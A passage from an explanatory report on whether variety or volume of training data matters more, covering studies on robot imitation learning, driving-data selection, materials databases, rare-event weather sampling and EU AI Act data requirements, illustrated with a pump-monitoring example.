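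The usual reasons for collecting more data from a group did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the original model did badly, gained nothing from a larger share. A group's sensitivity to its share of the data was related to how differently the pretrained model represented the two groups. Alloula and colleagues prove that if the representations of the two groups are nearly the same within each class, changing the mix of data used to retrain the model's last layer can have little effect specific to either group.

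Engineers could therefore compare the model's internal representations of a few high-load records with those of lower-load ones before paying for thousands more high-load records. But the models in these experiments had already trained on a random sample of the same dataset, so the excluded groups were missing only from fine-tuning. The results do not show that a model can perform well on a region missing from all of its training data.

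### Variety against volume in robot training

Experiments with robots can directly test whether it is better to record more situations or more examples of each. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people used hand-held grippers to demonstrate tasks such as pouring water. The researchers trained robots on demonstrations from up to 32 environments, then tested them on the same task in eight new ones. They ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

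Performance in new places kept improving as the number of training environments grew, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environments. Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. When each environment had its own object, the gains levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per environment.

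The researchers then applied this rule to two new tasks, with 32 environments and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. In new environments with new objects, the robots folded towels successfully in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%.

For arranging a computer mouse, the fitted curve implies that raising the score from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, about 37 times the 32 used. That estimate extends a line through six points and was not tested in the study. Performance also depended on pretraining. The water-pouring robot scored 0.90 with a pretrained image encoder, but 0.03 with the same encoder trained from scratch. Its visual variety therefore came from the pretraining data as well as the 32 environments.

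Later results are mostly consistent with this. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a 2025 study that held the number of samples fixed while increasing the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved, and with 104 locations it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that, once there was a moderate amount of data, recording people in more scenes reduced prediction error more than recording more in the same scenes. That study measured error on recorded data, which does not directly show how well a robot performs.

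*MolmoB0T* (2026) found the opposite in simulated training data. With the number of environments fixed at 5,000, increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved a robot's ability to pick up objects, but increasing the number of environments had little effect. The paper suggests that variety in shapes and interactions matters more than variety in appearance. If so, the two findings are compatible, because a new real kitchen changes the layout, lighting and clutter together, while a new simulated room may change little that affects the task.

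Counting environments is therefore a crude measure of variety. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that variety usually matters more than volume in robot learning, but controlled studies are still rare. It calls for experiments that vary the two independently. For the pump, 50 records from each of ten operating conditions will probably be more useful than 500 from one, as long as the conditions differ in ways that affect the readings.

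### Selecting data near the intended use

Driving companies often have the opposite problem, with far more recordings than they can train on. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Coverage*, select recordings that resemble the conditions a car will face. A language model turns each video clip into short statements, such as "a pedestrian crosses the crosswalk", and the method counts how often each statement applies to clips from the intended use. It then adds training clips one at a time, always choosing the one that brings the selected set's mix of statements closest to that target. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

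Σ p(s)·log[p(s)/q(s)],

where p(s) and q(s) are the frequencies of statement s in the target and in the selected clips.

Chang and colleagues compared this method with three others at equal budgets. One was the core-set method of Sener and Savarese, which spreads its choices over the whole pool. The table shows driving scores in simulation on a set of difficult scenes; higher scores are better. A budget of 1 is the size of an existing hand-selected training set, which scored 24.70.

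| Selection method | Budget of 0.5 | Budget of 1 | Budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.95 | 20.15 | 22.95 |
| Core-set | 20.77 | 23.63 | 25.89 |
| Removing repetitive clips | 18.44 | 23.45 | 26.03 |
| Matching the intended use | 20.62 | 24.42 | 26.40 |

Matching the data to the intended use did nearly as well as hand selection at the same budget, but it beat the next best method by less than one point and was slightly behind at half the budget. Its lead was larger when the target was a single city, where it scored 20.2 and the next best method scored 15.8.

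When Chang and colleagues gave extra weight to rare statements, the selected clips resembled the intended use less closely, but the score rose from 24.42 to 26.15. This is the conflict described earlier between mirroring a population and covering it. On difficult scenes, some extra coverage helped more than the poorer match hurt.

The comparison favours the new method, which chose its training clips using the test clips, though not the correct driving decisions for them. A fairer test would select data using one set of clips from a city and measure performance on another. The method also cannot select situations missing from the pool, such as a flooded road if no car has recorded one, and it may not select situations that are in the pool but missing from the target clips.

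### A materials database that covered more materials

Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, used software to extract measurements from published papers and build a database of electro-optic materials, which bend light differently in an electric field. At four stages, Datta left out one material at a time, trained a model on the others, and checked whether the model's predictions for the omitted material had a smaller error than predicting that material's average.

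| Materials in the database | Records | Held-out materials that beat the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 367 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 15 | 517 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| 19 | 400 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 22 | 448 | 9 of 13 | 69% |

The share rose sharply at first, and it did not fall when the number of records dropped from 517 to 400. That fits the view that variety matters more than volume. But the papers, the list of recognised materials and the software's checks also changed between stages, so Datta describes the result as a trend and not as proof. The tested materials changed too, and the new ones often had few records. This could explain the final drop from 80% to 69%, although with so few tests the drop may be due to chance.

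Beating the average is also a weak test. The final model's typical error in cross-validation was about a factor of two, and several of the tested materials had only three to five measurements. The labels were also unreliable, since only 51% of the extracted records were correct in every field when Datta compared the software's output with values checked by hand. A better experiment would train models on random subsets of materials from one fixed database and test them all on the same held-out materials.

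### Ways to obtain rare cases

Random data collection finds rare cases slowly, so engineers look for faster methods. A method's value depends on whether it adds new information about the world or only repeats what its designers already knew or its training data contained.

**Active learning** adds real information, because people or instruments supply the true label of each chosen example. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples the current model is least sure about. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) multiplied this uncertainty by a score for the combinations of feature values that an example would add to the labelled data. A missing pair adds 1/2 to the score and a missing triple adds 1/3, so the broader gap left by a missing pair counts for more.

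On six small public datasets, the combined method came first in six comparisons, and an established method, which picks the examples on which several models disagree most, came first in seven. Both methods can choose only from the examples in their pool. A pool of the pump's old records contains nothing above 80% load, so the engineers would have to choose new operating conditions and run the pump under them.

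**Deliberate fault tests** also add real information. The engineers could fit a worn bearing and run the pump at 85% load instead of waiting for a bearing to wear out. A hundred records from that bearing would still cover only one fault, so testing several bearings would be more useful. A bearing damaged in a workshop may vibrate differently from one worn by years of use. The engineers can create only the faults they have thought of, and can test them only at loads where a failure would be safe.

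**Simulation** works out the consequences of what its designers know. It can still teach the monitor something new, because equations of motion contain knowledge that is missing from 10,000 records. Such knowledge can carry over to the real world, as in *MolmoB0T*, where robots learned from simulated demonstrations and could then handle real objects. But if the designers leave a resonance at 85% load out of the pump's equations, every simulated record will leave it out too. A few real measurements could reveal the omission, which no number of simulated records can do.

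**Rare-event sampling** makes a simulator produce extremes more often. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) started 400 simulated summers in PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. At regular intervals, a fast AI model forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave, and the algorithm copied those and stopped some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated probability of a heatwave.

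With 400 simulations, the method accurately estimated heatwaves expected as rarely as once in 50,000 years, while an ordinary set of 400 was accurate only to about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, the method reduced computation by a factor of up to about 100, although for the probability of heatwaves in France the factor peaked at 25 and then fell to 10. The AI model on its own gave wrong frequencies even for events expected once a decade, so it was useful for guiding the simulations but could not replace them.

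Researchers can therefore use the method to learn what PlaSim predicts about rare heatwaves with far less computing. It adds no evidence that PlaSim is accurate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how closely the model's extremes match real ones.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for extreme storms more directly. They started with the weather that produced Hurricane Fiona in 2022 and used a partly machine-learned weather model to find small changes that would instead produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm followed a path similar to Sandy's and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to producing such a storm.

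Such storms could help planners or serve as artificial training data, but the method gives no probabilities, so engineers would not know how much weight to give each storm. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, so a network trained on these storms could learn about unusual paths but might learn the wrong wind structure near the centre.

Generated images draw on the data used to train the image generator. In *Chameleon*, Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh (2024) used DALL·E 2 to create pictures of people from under-represented groups. Their system finds the smallest set of images that would fill the gaps, then gives the generator a description and an existing picture to modify. It discards images that look unlike the existing dataset or that human raters find less realistic than real photographs. Erfanian and colleagues report that a classifier's performance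 gap on the under-represented groups fell significantly after they added the images.

DALL·E 2 learned from many pictures outside the dataset, so its images can add something the dataset lacked. They can also add the generator's mistakes about how members of a group look, which raters may not notice. The filter rejects images that look unlike the existing data. This keeps out errors, but it may also exclude accurate images of people or settings that the dataset missed. A generator trained only on the pump's records would be weaker still, because it would have no outside source of facts about 90% load and, like SMOTE, could only rework those records.

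### What guidance and law ask of datasets

In *Sufficiency of training data*, part of the University of York's guidance on safety-critical AI, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson list four properties a dataset should have. It should be relevant to the intended use, complete across the range of inputs, balanced among features and classes, and accurate. A dataset of German road signs, for example, would not be relevant to a car in the UK. Ashmore and colleagues treat completeness and balance separately because completeness compares the data with the conditions of use, while balance concerns only proportions within the dataset. They also recommend producing the data for final verification independently of the training data.

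In aviation, EASA's concept paper likewise asks for data that are both complete and representative.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets comparable legal requirements for high-risk systems, which could include a pump monitor that acts as a safety component in a public water supply. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must reflect the setting where the system will be used, and developers must identify gaps that would prevent compliance and decide how to address them.

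The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the date these requirements would start to apply to most high-risk systems, and August 2027 for those in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first date until as late as December 2027 and the second until as late as August 2028. The dates developers must meet depend on whether lawmakers adopted that proposal, and in what form.

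York's guidance, EASA's paper and Article 10 do not specify how many records a cell needs, how wide a load band may be, what imbalance ratio is acceptable or how far from its training data a model may operate. A single threshold is unlikely to suit every system, since 50 demonstrations per environment were enough for a robot to learn to fold towels, but 50 high-load records might not contain any pump faults.
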